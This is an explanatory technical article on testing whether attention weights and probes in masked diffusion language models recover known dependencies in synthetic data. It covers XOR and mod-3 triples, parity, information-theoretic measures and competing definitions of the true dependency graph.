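# Testing attention maps and probes on synthetic sequences with a known dependency structure

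## Why dependency signals are tested on artificial data

A dependency signal, or signal, is a number that a language model computes and that researchers treat as evidence that words depend on each other. For example, if the model puts a high weight on one word while processing another, they infer that the two words are dependent. Nobody knows the true dependencies in ordinary text, so researchers also test signals on artificial sequences. They write rules that determine which tokens depend on each other, train a small model on sequences that follow those rules, and check whether the signal recovers the dependencies.

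### Attention weights, hidden states and probes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes iLLaDA, a model with about 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 155,136 tokens. For every position in the text, iLLaDA holds a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state. At first the hidden state encodes only the token at that position, and then each of 32 layers modifies it. By the last layer it reflects much of the surrounding text, and the model turns it into a prediction.

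Information moves from one position to another only through attention. Each layer of iLLaDA has 32 attention heads, which work side by side. From the hidden state at position i, a head computes a query vector qᵢ, and from the hidden state at each position j it computes a key vector kⱼ. The attention weight from i to j is then

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all positions m. The weights from position i are positive and add up to 1. The head uses them to take a weighted average of information from all positions, and the layer adds the result to the hidden state at i. So aᵢⱼ is the share of position j in what one head brings to position i. It leaves open what the head carries over from j, and what later layers do with it. With 32 layers of 32 heads there are 1,024 such maps for a single text, and the weight from i to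 j usually differs from the weight from j to i. Anyone who wants one map has to select or average.

A probe is a second, much smaller model that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the hidden states of a frozen language model. If the probe does well on new texts, the hidden states contain the information, but the language model doesn't necessarily use it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the peak of this work between 2016 and 2019 and still urges care about what the presence of information proves. Probes are also limited because the researcher must define the property in advance, as the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out. Training a probe for dependence therefore requires examples with the correct dependencies already marked.

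### Why a masked diffusion model needs a dependency map

Most large language models write from left to right. A masked diffusion model can fill in positions in any order, and its attention runs in both directions. iLLaDA is one of these, and its pre-training objective is that of its predecessor LLaDA, the model introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025). Training goes as follows. Take a text and draw a number t at random between 0 and 1. Replace each token, independently and with probability t, by a special mask token. The model receives the damaged text and predicts the original token at every masked position at once. The loss is

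loss = −(1/t) · Σᵢ log p(original token at i | damaged text)

with the sum over masked positions only. Older masked language models hid a fixed share of the tokens. Because t varies here, training covers everything from a text with a single gap to a completely blank one, and the finished model can start from a row of masks. It predicts all of them, keeps some of the predictions, and repeats the process with the kept tokens now visible.

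The loss has one term for each masked position and none for pairs of positions. A model minimizes it by predicting, separately at each position, how often each token occurs there given the visible text. It outputs 155,136 probabilities per position, which don't show which tokens at different positions occur together. A full table of joint probabilities for two positions would need about 24 billion entries.

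*Variational Masked Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Schwing and Zhao, 2025) illustrates the trouble this causes with a prompt that asks for a poker hand with a two-word name. Suppose there are four equally likely answers: "high card", "two pair", "full house" and "straight flush". A perfectly trained model gives "high", "two", "full" and "straight" a probability of 1/4 each at the first position, and does the same for "card", "pair", "house" and "flush" at the second. Both distributions are correct. But if the sampler draws both words at once, it draws them independently, and only 4 of the 16 possible combinations are on the list, so three quarters of the results are wrong, such as "full flush" or "high house". If the sampler drew "full" first and then ran the model again, it would get "house" at the second position.

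The same authors measured the effect on two-token sequences in which the second token is always the first plus one, with 9 followed by 0, so ten of the hundred possible pairs are valid. When a standard masked diffusion model filled both positions in one step, 10.18% of its pairs were valid, about the rate expected from random guessing. When it filled one position and then the other, 99.97% were valid. The model had therefore learned the rule, and the errors came from filling both positions at once.

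Taking the most probable token at each position, instead of drawing at random, doesn't fix this. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* (2025) gives an example with 100 sequences: 34 begin with AB, 21 with AB′, 35 with A′B and 10 with A′B′. A fully trained model gives A a probability of 55% at the first position and B 69% at the second, so the sampler picks AB, although A′B is the most common pair. The gap is small here (34 against 35), but the two separate distributions would not show it if it were large.

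Filling one position at a time avoids the problem, but 256 tokens then take 256 passes through the model. Many samplers therefore fill several positions at once when the model assigns a high probability to the token chosen for each. This limits the error, since two tokens that each have a probability of 90% must occur together at least 80% of the time. With ten such tokens, however, that lower bound falls to zero. A strict threshold also delays independent positions that could safely be filled together.

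The sampler has no map of which masked positions depend on which. In *DAPD*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) take that map from the model's attention weights, which the model computes anyway, and fill positions together only if the weights between them are low. They reason that if position i puts almost no weight on position j, the prediction at i should hardly change once the token at j becomes visible. This intuition is unproven, and they call attention a "practical proxy" for conditional dependence, so how good a proxy it is has to be tested.

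### Natural text has no answer key

In the sentence "Several ravens flew out of their nests", an attention map that links "ravens" with "flew" looks right, but so does one that links "ravens" with "nests", since ravens have nests. A reader can find a plausible explanation for almost any strong link, but has no known answer to check it against.

Linguists have annotated thousands of sentences by hand with grammatical links between words, but these links often don't match statistical dependence, so they make a poor answer key for testing dependency signals. Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, measured how far the two agree. They used language models to estimate how much more probable each word becomes when another word is visible, joined the words of each sentence into the tree with the highest total, and compared the trees with hand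 annotation for 1,700 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. For the seven pretrained transformers they tried on English, between 38% and 48% of the links agreed, compared with 22% for random trees and 49% for trees that joined every word to its neighbour.

Mismatches between the models' estimates and the grammatical annotation could be the fault of either. *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* (2021) suggests that the annotation is responsible for at least some of them. For instance, the paper's statistical measure links "either" with "or", which clearly depend on each other, but the annotation follows a different convention. Natural text offers no general way to tell whether a signal that disagrees with the annotation is wrong or has picked up a dependency that the annotation doesn't record.

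Researchers also had no answer key in the best-known dispute about attention, in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether attention weights show why a model made its prediction. They worked mainly with recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, on tasks such as judging film reviews. Attention agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance. On one large set of reviews, its average rank correlation with a gradient-based measure was about 0.37, where 1 would mean that both ranked the words in the same order. They could also often swap in very different weights without changing the output. In one negative review, the model's attention focused on "waste", but the prediction stayed the same when they used weights that focused on "was" instead.

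Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false, and that the swapped weights didn't come from a trained model. They also checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. On a news-classification task, a model with all its attention weights fixed to be equal scored 0.960, against 0.964 for the ordinary model, so that task couldn't show whether attention explains predictions. They did manage to train whole models that reached the same predictions with different attention, but the resulting weights mostly worked poorly when used to guide a simpler model. They concluded that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

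The debate has since moved to transformers. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24% in several language models and found no net improvement in prediction. However, they confirmed the increase only over a distance of five tokens, while the null results concern much longer distances.

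Whether attention explains a prediction is a different question from whether it tracks dependence in the data. A sampler like that of Kim and colleagues only needs high weights to coincide with strong dependence, whatever their causal role. But the 2019 papers had no external standard for either question. Jain and Wallace wrote that they did not consider their comparison measures "ground truth", and when two imperfect measures disagree, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is inaccurate.

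### The four steps of the test

Artificial data provides the otherwise missing known dependency structure against which signals can be tested. The researcher chooses a dependency graph, generates data from it, and trains a model until it has learned the data. The researcher then extracts the dependency signal from the model and scores it against the graph. An error at any step can make the final score meaningless.

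The data must contain the intended dependencies and no others. In the nine-token dataset of Kim and colleagues, five tokens are free and the other four follow from neighbouring pairs of them. The researcher must also define an edge, since the same data can yield different graphs under different definitions. The positions of the tokens must not reveal which ones are dependent, because attention tends to fall with distance. In GPT-2, a small older language model, Dangal and Shakya measured an average weight about 90% lower at 50 tokens back than at 5. If dependent tokens always sat side by side, a signal that measured only closeness would pass. The data should also include dependencies that are hard to detect, such as triples in which any two tokens look unrelated until the third is known.

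The model also has to learn the rules. If it hasn't, a flat attention map may be an accurate picture of a model with no dependencies in it, and we can't judge the signal by its failure. If the signal passes anyway, it must have picked up the graph from something else, such as the positions of the tokens. Researchers can check whether the model has learned the rules by letting it generate sequences one token at a time and counting how many obey them. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, 99.97% did. A model that produced the same valid pair every time would score 100%, so they also compared the distribution of generated pairs with the true one. The divergence was 0.001 for one-at-a-time filling and 2.3 for joint filling, where 0 is a perfect match. Kim and colleagues trained 30 models for 20,000 steps each but don't report how often the models satisfied the rules. Their attention scores do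 separate true edges from non-edges, which would be odd if the models had learned nothing, but this evidence is indirect and comes from the signal being tested.

The researcher should decide which layers and heads to read, and how to average them, before looking at the dependency graph. With 1,024 maps to choose from, one may fit by luck. The researcher must also record which tokens were visible when the signal was read, since two tokens can be independent in one context and strongly dependent in another. A powerful probe can also learn the rules from its own training examples instead of finding them in the hidden states. Artificial data does remove the objection that Wiegreffe and Pinter raised about the news task. When a rule determines one token from others, a transformer can't predict that token without moving information between positions, and it can only do this through attention.

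Finally, the score should be compared with baselines. These should include chance, at a minimum, and the crude rule "join the neighbours", which did well against the grammar trees. The score should also be averaged over many training runs and reported with its spread, because a signal that recovers the graph in one run may miss it in the next. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the same network from eight different random starting points, and on one medical task the attention weights for some cases varied a good deal from run to run.

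## XOR-like triples and why pairwise measures miss them

An XOR-like triple is a set of three tokens of which any two are independent, while any two together fix the third. The simplest version uses bits. Toss two fair coins, record them as a and b (0 or 1), and set c = a XOR b, which is 0 if a and b agree and 1 if they differ. Only four sequences can occur, each with probability 1/4:

| a | b | c |
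|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns contain each of the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 once, as expected of two unrelated fair coins, but together they determine the third column. Since a = b XOR c also holds, the data don't show that c is the result and the other two are inputs.

The nine-token dataset of Kim and colleagues uses a version with three values. Here a and b are independent and uniform on 0, 1 and 2, and y = (a + b) mod 3, the remainder after dividing a + b by 3. Nine sequences can occur, each with probability 1/9. This table gives y for each choice of a and b:

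| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 0** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **a = 1** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **a = 2** | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each value of y appears once in every row and once in every column, so knowing only a or only b rules out no value of y. Given y and b, subtraction gives a.

### Counting the dependence in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a token X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

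H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a uniform choice among three values has log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. The joint entropy of several tokens is calculated by counting each combination of their values as one outcome. The XOR triple has four equally likely combinations, so its joint entropy is 2 bits. The mod-3 triple has nine, so its joint entropy is about 3.170 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which seeing one token reduces the uncertainty about another, on average:

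I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Any pair in the XOR triple gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits, and any pair in the mod-3 triple gives 1.585 + 1.585 − 3.170 = 0. Conditional mutual information asks the same question when a third token Z is already visible:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X,Z) + H(Y,Z) − H(X,Y,Z) − H(Z)

For the XOR triple, the conditional mutual information I(a; b | c) is 2 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Once c is known, a is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but b now determines which. For the mod-3 triple, the value is 1.585 bits.

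Total correlation measures the dependence among all the variables in a group. It is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, so it is 3 − 2 = 1 bit for the XOR triple and 4.755 − 3.170 = 1.585 bits for the mod-3 triple. *Contrasting with Symile* (Saporta, Puli and colleagues, 2024) splits the total correlation of three variables into a pairwise part and a conditional part. Three times the total correlation equals twice the sum of the three pairwise mutual informations plus the sum of the three conditional ones. For XOR, this gives 3 · 1 = 2 · 0 + (1 + 1 + 1), so the pairwise part is zero.

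For a masked diffusion model, total correlation also measures the error introduced by filling several positions at once, as Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues explain in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (2026). For the two-word poker hands above, this error is 2 bits. For an XOR triple, it is 1 bit if the sampler fills all three positions together. Filling a and b together introduces no error while c is still masked, but 1 bit of error if c is already visible. The nine-token dataset has four mod-3 constraints and a total correlation of 6.34 bits. If a sampler filled all nine positions in one step, only one sequence in 81 would satisfy all four constraints.

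Asadov and colleagues estimated total correlation in blocks of four neighbouring tokens in four large masked diffusion models. In three of them, it averaged between 1.7 and 5.5 bits, depending on the model and how much of the surrounding text was visible. These totals don't show how much of the dependence is pairwise.

### What a pairwise measure finds

A pairwise measure, such as correlation or mutual information, uses only two tokens at a time. In the nine-token dataset all 36 pairs are independent, so every such measure is zero for all of them and can't separate the 12 pairs that share a constraint from the 24 that don't. This makes the data useful for testing attention, because attention weights that do separate the two groups must reflect either something that pairwise statistics of the data don't contain or, as discussed above, an unrelated cue to the graph, such as position.

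Saporta and colleagues demonstrated this failure in a trained system. CLIP matches images with captions by giving high similarity to pairs that belong together. Researchers often extend it to three kinds of data by training on each pair separately and adding up the similarities. On XOR triples, this extension predicted b from a and c with a chance accuracy of 0.5, although a and c determine b completely. The models in this experiment were linear, but more flexible ones wouldn't have helped. The score for b = 1 minus the score for b = 0 would still be the sum of one term that depends on a and another that depends on c. XOR requires this sum to be negative when a and c are 00 or 11 and positive when they are 01 or 10. That is impossible because the sums for 00 and 11 add up to the same total as the sums for 01 and 10.

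Information theorists call this kind of dependence synergy, and *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) presents XOR as the standard example. Each input alone gives 0 bits of information about the output, but both together give 1 bit. Any method that adds up the effects of single tokens will therefore miss this dependence. The same problem arises with measures based on revealing tokens.

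The pairwise mutual information is zero because the coins are fair. If a and b each come up 1 with a probability of 70%, then a and c have about 0.1 bits of mutual information, and a pairwise measure with enough data can detect the dependency. A designer who wants a strict test should therefore draw the free tokens uniformly, as Kim and colleagues did.

### XOR as the extreme of three-way interaction

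XOR is the strongest possible three-way dependence between bits under a definition from the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari, which Hernández, Zanette and Samengo (2015) use in *Information-theoretical analysis of the statistical dependencies among three variables*. The definition considers all distributions of three variables in which each pair of variables takes each combination of values as often as in the true distribution. The one with the highest entropy adds no structure beyond the pairs. The triple interaction is the entropy of this distribution minus the entropy of the true one.

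For XOR the pair tables are uniform, so the highest-entropy distribution that matches them is three independent fair coins, with 3 bits of entropy. The XOR distribution has 2 bits. The triple interaction is the difference, 1 bit, which is the most that three binary variables can have. Amari proved that only XOR and its negation, in which c is 1 when a and b agree, reach this maximum.

Hernández and colleagues also write that XOR is the only way in which three binary variables can interact as a triple. This is true in the sense that, with the pair tables held fixed, the joint distribution can change only by adding or removing some of the XOR pattern. The interaction can still be weaker than an exact XOR. For example, if the fair-coin rule c = a XOR b holds in 90% of sequences and fails in the rest, the triple interaction falls to 0.53 bits, and every pair still shares 0 bits.

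The uniqueness theorem covers only binary variables, so it doesn't apply directly to the mod-3 triple. But the same paper derives a general upper bound: the triple interaction can't exceed the smallest of the three single entropies. For variables with three values, that entropy is at most log₂ 3, and the mod-3 triple reaches this limit. Other rules, such as y = (a + 2b + 1) mod 3, also reach it, but they are all relabellings of the same table.

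### Designs that pairwise statistics already solve

Many synthetic datasets are easier. The simplest contain copied tokens, or tokens that follow from a single other token by a fixed rule, as in the two-token sequences of Zhang and colleagues, where the second is the first plus one. In a Markov chain, each token depends directly only on the one before it. Suppose a chain of bits repeats the previous bit with probability 90%. The table compares three tokens from each design, in bits:

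| Design | Shared by a pair | Shared by a pair once the third token is visible | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mod-3 sum | 0 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Three copies of one coin | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Markov chain | 0.53 for neighbours, 0.32 for the two ends | 0.21 for neighbours, 0 for the two ends | 1.06 |

In the chain, the two ends also share mutual information, but less than neighbours do, so ranking the pairs by mutual information still recovers the chain. Three copies have a higher total correlation than XOR and are trivial to detect. The difficulty of a test therefore depends on how much of the dependence is visible in pairs, not on the total amount.

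*Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information* (2019) introduces the O-information, which is positive when variables mostly share the same randomness and negative when they are mostly bound by a joint constraint. For three or more bits, only copies reach the maximum and only XOR reaches the minimum, apart from versions with 0 and 1 swapped.

Physicists often use a third easy design, pairwise couplings. Each pair of positions has a coupling strength, and the probability of a sequence depends on the sum of its pair terms. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) describes how one layer of simplified attention, with weights that depend on position but not on the tokens, can recover such couplings exactly. Attention that has learned only pairwise statistics can therefore succeed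 on this design.

They then generated sequences of 20 tokens with interactions among four tokens at a time. A one-layer model never did better than the best pairwise approximation. A three-layer model plateaued at that level, then at the best three-way approximation, and only then learned the four-way interactions. So on mixed data, the loss can drop and level off when the model has learned only the pairwise interactions. An isolated XOR triple has no such intermediate stage, because its best pairwise approximation is no better than chance.

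### Parity of k bits

Parity extends XOR to more tokens. It adds one bit to k independent fair bits, and the added bit is 0 if an even number of them are 1 and 1 otherwise. As in the triple, any k of the k + 1 tokens determine the remaining one, and *Synergy as the failure of distributivity* (2024) uses this symmetry to define the general case. Any k of the tokens are fully independent. The total correlation is (k + 1) − k = 1 bit for any k.

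With k = 3, this gives four coins that always show an even number of heads. Any two or three of the coins are independent, so the rule can't be detected without looking at all four. Asadov and colleagues use a similar example, four coins with exactly two heads, which has a higher total correlation of 1.415 bits. A pairwise measure does detect the dependence in their example, because two coins agree only a third of the time instead of half.

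Parity becomes hard to learn when the model must first discover which bits matter. Suppose a sequence has n random bits followed by the parity of k of them. When k = 6, a learner that has found five of the relevant bits predicts the parity no better than one that has found none. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that correlations with the answer give no feedback until the guessed set is exactly right. The data contain enough information to identify the set after roughly k log n examples, and without noise, linear algebra mod 2 finds it quickly. But methods that learn from noisy averages over the data, as gradient training roughly does, need a number of queries that grows like n^k. For n = 20, n^k is 400 when k = 2 and 64 million when k = 6.

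Networks can still learn small cases. Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 10, 20 and 30 bits with k from 2 to 4. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs in each setting succeeded within 100,000 steps, although the transformers needed batches of 16 or more. Most training curves stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, so a run with a flat curve may still succeed. They also note that parities are easier to learn from some non-uniform inputs. This fits with the leak from biased coins, since the statistics that make the test easier to pass also help the model to learn.

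Transformers are also biased towards functions whose output seldom changes when one input bit flips. Parity goes against this bias because its output changes every time one of its k bits flips. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that the bias makes transformers worse at learning Boolean functions from noisy inputs.

Masked diffusion training seems to help models learn parity. In *Tuning the Implicit Regularizer of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Huang and Mirzasoleiman (2026) used sequences of 20 random bits followed by the parity of a secret set of 6, one of 38,760 possible sets. They trained a small transformer in two ways and tested it on new sequences with only the parity bit masked. When it was trained only to predict the parity bit, it soon reached 100% accuracy on the training sequences but stayed at 50% on new ones for a long time before generalising. When it was trained to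 fill in randomly masked tokens, its accuracy on training and new sequences rose almost together.

Their explanation is that the model can learn the rule from masks that hide exactly one of the k + 1 tokens in the constraint, because the visible tokens then determine the hidden one. When a mask hides more than one, none of the hidden tokens can be predicted, and the loss penalises confident answers, which discourages memorising. If each token is masked with probability t, the share of masks that hide exactly one is (k + 1) · t · (1 − t)^k, averaged over t. When t is uniform between 0 and 1, as in LLaDA, this share is 1/(k + 2), which is a quarter of masks for a triple (k = 2) and an eighth for a parity of 6 bits (k = 6).

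In the experiment, learning was fastest with t drawn from 0 to 0.2 or from 0 to 0.3, where the formula gives 31% useful masks. Learning was slower and less stable with upper limits of 0.1 (23%) and 0.4 (28%). This ordering fits the theory, but the experiment covers only one parity task, and the gap between 28% and 31% looks small for a visible difference in training.

In a side experiment, Huang and Mirzasoleiman fixed all attention weights to be equal, and the model still learned the parity. Equal weights pass information from every token to every position, and the rest of the network can pick out the relevant tokens. A model can therefore learn the rule perfectly even when its attention map is flat.

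### How long to make the constraints

A longer constraint is a stricter test, because it rules out signals that detect only pairs, then those that detect only triples, and so on. But the model may never learn it, and then the test says nothing about the signal. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, measured where this happens for small GPT-style transformers that had to predict the parity of half the bits in a sequence. In 10,000 steps, the best models reliably learned parities on 16-bit sequences, with 8 relevant bits. The results for 18 bits depended heavily on the amount of data and training:

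| Training sequences | Steps | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 sequences the model memorised the data, and with 80,000 it needed ten times as many steps to learn anything. At 22 bits the best test accuracy was 70.2%, after 300,000 steps. Models trained on fresh sequences in every batch, which are easy to generate with synthetic data, did worst and failed to learn parities of 12 or more bits within 10,000 steps. Paren trained the models only to predict the label, so the limits may differ under masked diffusion. Still, a designer who uses long parities should expect to tune the amount of data as well as the training time, and should check accuracy on unseen sequences.

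The nine-token dataset is at the easy end of this range. Each constraint has only two inputs, and there are 3⁵ = 243 valid sequences. A model can see all of them many times, and memorising them amounts to learning the distribution. But the dataset doesn't test whether a signal can detect constraints that involve four or more tokens.

Designers can also break a long parity into steps by adding the running results to the sequence as tokens. For four bits, the first running result is x₁ XOR x₂, the second is the first XOR x₃, and the third is the second XOR x₄. Each step is then an ordinary XOR triple that a small model can learn, but the triples overlap, which makes it harder to tell which tokens depend on which. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a similar simplification in a related setting, where revealing one bit reduces a parity of three bits to a parity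 of two.

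## Which graph is the true one

To score a signal against a known graph, the researcher must decide which pairs of tokens count as connected. For the nine-token dataset, three reasonable definitions give 12, 2 and 0 edges.

### The nine-token dataset

Kim and colleagues start each sequence with five free tokens, X1 to X5, which they draw independently and uniformly from 0, 1 and 2. Four more tokens follow from the rule

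Yi = (Xi + Xi+1) mod 3, for i = 1, 2, 3, 4

If the free tokens are 2, 0, 1, 1 and 2, the full sequence is:

| X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | X5 | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 | Y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Each rule forms an XOR-like triple, and neighbouring triples share a token. For example, X2 helps determine both Y1 and Y2. This overlap causes most of the complications described below.

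### Three definitions, three counts

The constraint graph joins two tokens when they appear in the same constraint. Each of the four constraints involves three tokens, so it adds a triangle to the graph. No pair of tokens appears in two constraints, so the graph has 4 · 3 = 12 edges among the 36 possible pairs. X2, X3 and X4 each belong to two triangles and have a degree (number of edges) of 4. The other six tokens have a degree of 2.

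The pairwise Markov graph joins two tokens when they remain dependent after all the others are known. To find its edges, hide two tokens and check how many valid sequences fit the seven visible ones. If only one fits, both hidden tokens are fixed, and two fixed tokens can't depend on each other. An edge therefore requires two valid sequences that differ in exactly those two places:

- If no X token differs, no Y token can differ either.
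- If only X1 differs, Y1 must differ too, and nothing else does. This gives the edge X1–Y1. In the same way, a change in X5 alone gives X5–Y4.
- If only X2, X3 or X4 differs, two Y tokens change with it, which makes three differences.
- If two X tokens differ, at least one Y token depends on only one of them and changes as well, which again makes at least three differences.

So the pairwise Markov graph has only two edges, X1–Y1 and X5–Y4. Each carries 1.585 bits of conditional mutual information, the same as in an isolated mod-3 triple.

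The context-dependence graph joins two masked tokens when they are dependent given only the tokens visible now. *Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (Azangulov, Pandeva et al., 2025) uses this notion of dependence. It defines one token as contextually independent of another if, given the visible text, revealing the second token doesn't change the distribution of the first. When all nine tokens are masked, all 36 pairs are independent, so this graph has no edges.

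Kim and colleagues publish the construction and the triangles. The two smaller counts are calculations from that construction.

### Why the definitions disagree

A Markov random field is a set of random variables together with a graph whose missing edges stand for independence. Statisticians state this in several ways, of which three matter here:

- **Factorised form:** the joint probability is a product of functions, each of which uses only tokens that are all joined to one another.
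- **Global form:** if every path between two groups of tokens passes through a third group, the two groups are independent given the third.
- **Pairwise form:** two tokens without an edge are independent given all the others.

The factorised form implies the global form, which implies the pairwise form, as *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) explains. *Factorization of Discrete Probability Distributions* (2013), following a 1996 textbook by the statistician Steffen Lauritzen, notes that each weaker form usually allows distributions that the stronger one excludes. Under the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, the three forms are equivalent if the distribution is positive, meaning that every possible sequence has a probability above zero.

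The nine-token dataset is far from positive, because nine tokens with three values each allow 3⁹ = 19,683 sequences and only 243 of them occur. Its distribution still factorises over the triangles. The probability of a sequence is 1/243 times four factors, one for each constraint, and each factor equals 1 if its constraint holds and 0 if it doesn't. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) proves that such a product satisfies the global form for the constraint graph, even when some factors are zero.

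The two-edge graph satisfies only the pairwise form. X2, X3 and Y2 have no edges in that graph, so the global form requires them to be independent of one another, but X2 and X3 together determine Y2.

The simplest example of the same failure is three copies of one coin flip. Any two copies are independent given the third, so the pairwise Markov graph is empty, although the coins always agree. *Introduction to Machine Learning* gives a less obvious example with six variables in a ring, each joined to its two neighbours. Variables 1, 2, 4 and 5 are always equal, while 3 and 6 vary independently. Each variable is independent of the rest given its neighbours. In the graph, 3 and 6 separate the pair (1, 2) from the pair (4, 5), which implies that the two pairs are independent given 3 and 6, but they always match.

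An exact constraint alone doesn't remove edges. In an isolated mod-3 triple, any two tokens are dependent once the third is visible, so the pairwise Markov graph is the full triangle. Some edges disappear in the nine-token dataset because X2, X3 and X4 each appear in two constraints. For example, if we hide X2 and Y1, we can still recover X2 by subtracting X3 from Y2, and then Y1 follows from X1 and X2. X1 and X5 appear in only one constraint each, so we can't recover them from a second one.

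### A little noise restores the edges

Suppose the designer adds errors to the Y tokens. Each Yi independently has probability ε of taking one of the two wrong values, chosen at random. All 19,683 sequences are now possible. X3 and Y2 no longer determine X2, so Y1 adds some information about it. For any small ε, two tokens are dependent given the other seven if they share a constraint, and independent given the other seven otherwise. The pairwise Markov graph then has exactly the 12 edges of the triangles.

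The strength of each edge can be calculated. Let H₁ be the entropy of one error, and let H₂ and H₃ be the entropies of the sum mod 3 of two and three independent errors. Take the edge X2–Y1. When the other seven tokens are visible, Y2 and X3 give X2 up to one error, and Y1 then equals a known number plus two errors. Seeing X2 removes one of the two, so the edge is worth H₂ − H₁ bits. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

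| Edges | Conditional mutual information | No noise | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1–Y1 and X5–Y4 | log₂ 3 − H₁ | 1.585 | 1.49 | 1.02 |
| X1–X2, X4–X5, and the six edges between X2, X3 or X4 and a Y token | H₂ − H₁ | 0 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| X2–X3 and X3–X4 | 2H₂ − H₁ − H₃ | 0 | 0.008 | 0.10 |
| The 24 pairs without a shared constraint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of edges jumps from 2 to 12 with any noise, but the strengths of the new edges grow gradually from zero. With 1% noise, X1–Y1 is still almost 180 times as strong as X2–X3. A graph that treats all 12 edges alike doesn't show this difference, but a signal that measured conditional dependence perfectly would.

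The same problem affects the trained model. Its output probabilities come from exponentials, so they are never exactly zero, and even a model trained on perfect data has some noise of its own. Its pairwise Markov graph, in the strict sense, therefore depends on its small errors. A large model's predictions for different positions also may not fit together into any single joint distribution. Asadov and colleagues illustrate this with two fair bits. If the bits agree 90% of the time when the model fills them in one order, and disagree 90% of the time when it fills them in the other, there is no single distribution from which to read a graph.

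### The graph that Kim and colleagues score against

Kim and colleagues define a Markov random field in the pairwise form. They note that the factorised form is equivalent when the distribution is positive, then use the four triangles as the ground truth for data whose distribution isn't positive. They justify the triangles by noting that Xi and Xi+1 become dependent given Yi. That is correct, but it conditions on Yi alone, while their definition conditions on all the other tokens.

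This is consistent because the pairwise form only requires tokens without an edge between them to be independent given the rest, so adding edges removes requirements. The triangles, the two-edge graph and the complete graph with all 36 edges therefore all satisfy the definition, which means it doesn't determine which pairs should get high scores.

The global form gives a better reason to choose the triangles, because removing any of their edges would violate it. If we removed X2–X3, for example, every remaining path between X2 and X3 would pass through Y2. The global form would then require X2 and X3 to be independent given Y2, which they aren't. The triangles are a sensible answer key, provided we read a high score as "these tokens share a rule" and not as "these tokens are dependent given everything else".

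The choice of graph has a large effect on the score. The AUC, a common measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen edge scores higher than a randomly chosen non-edge, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector of pairwise Markov dependence gives a positive score to X1–Y1 and X5–Y4 and zero to all other pairs, so two of the 12 edges beat every non-edge and the other ten tie with every non-edge. Its AUC against the triangles is (2 + 10 · ½) / 12, or about 0.58. A perfect detector of context dependence would score 0.5 when everything is masked, the same as guessing. Attention averaged 0.928, so it must reflect something other than these two kinds of dependence.

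### Revealing tokens creates and removes dependencies

Each token that a masked diffusion model reveals changes the dependencies among the tokens that are still masked. To update the constraint graph, we only have to delete the revealed tokens and their edges. *Introduction to Machine Learning* proves that the remaining graph is still valid for the masked tokens. The context-dependence graph, however, can gain edges as well as lose them.

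Take the sample sequence above and reveal its tokens in the order X2, X4, X3, X1, X5. The table counts the edges among the tokens that are still masked:

| Token revealed | Constraint graph | Pairwise Markov graph | Context-dependence graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| X2 = 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| X4 = 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| X3 = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X1 = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X5 = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

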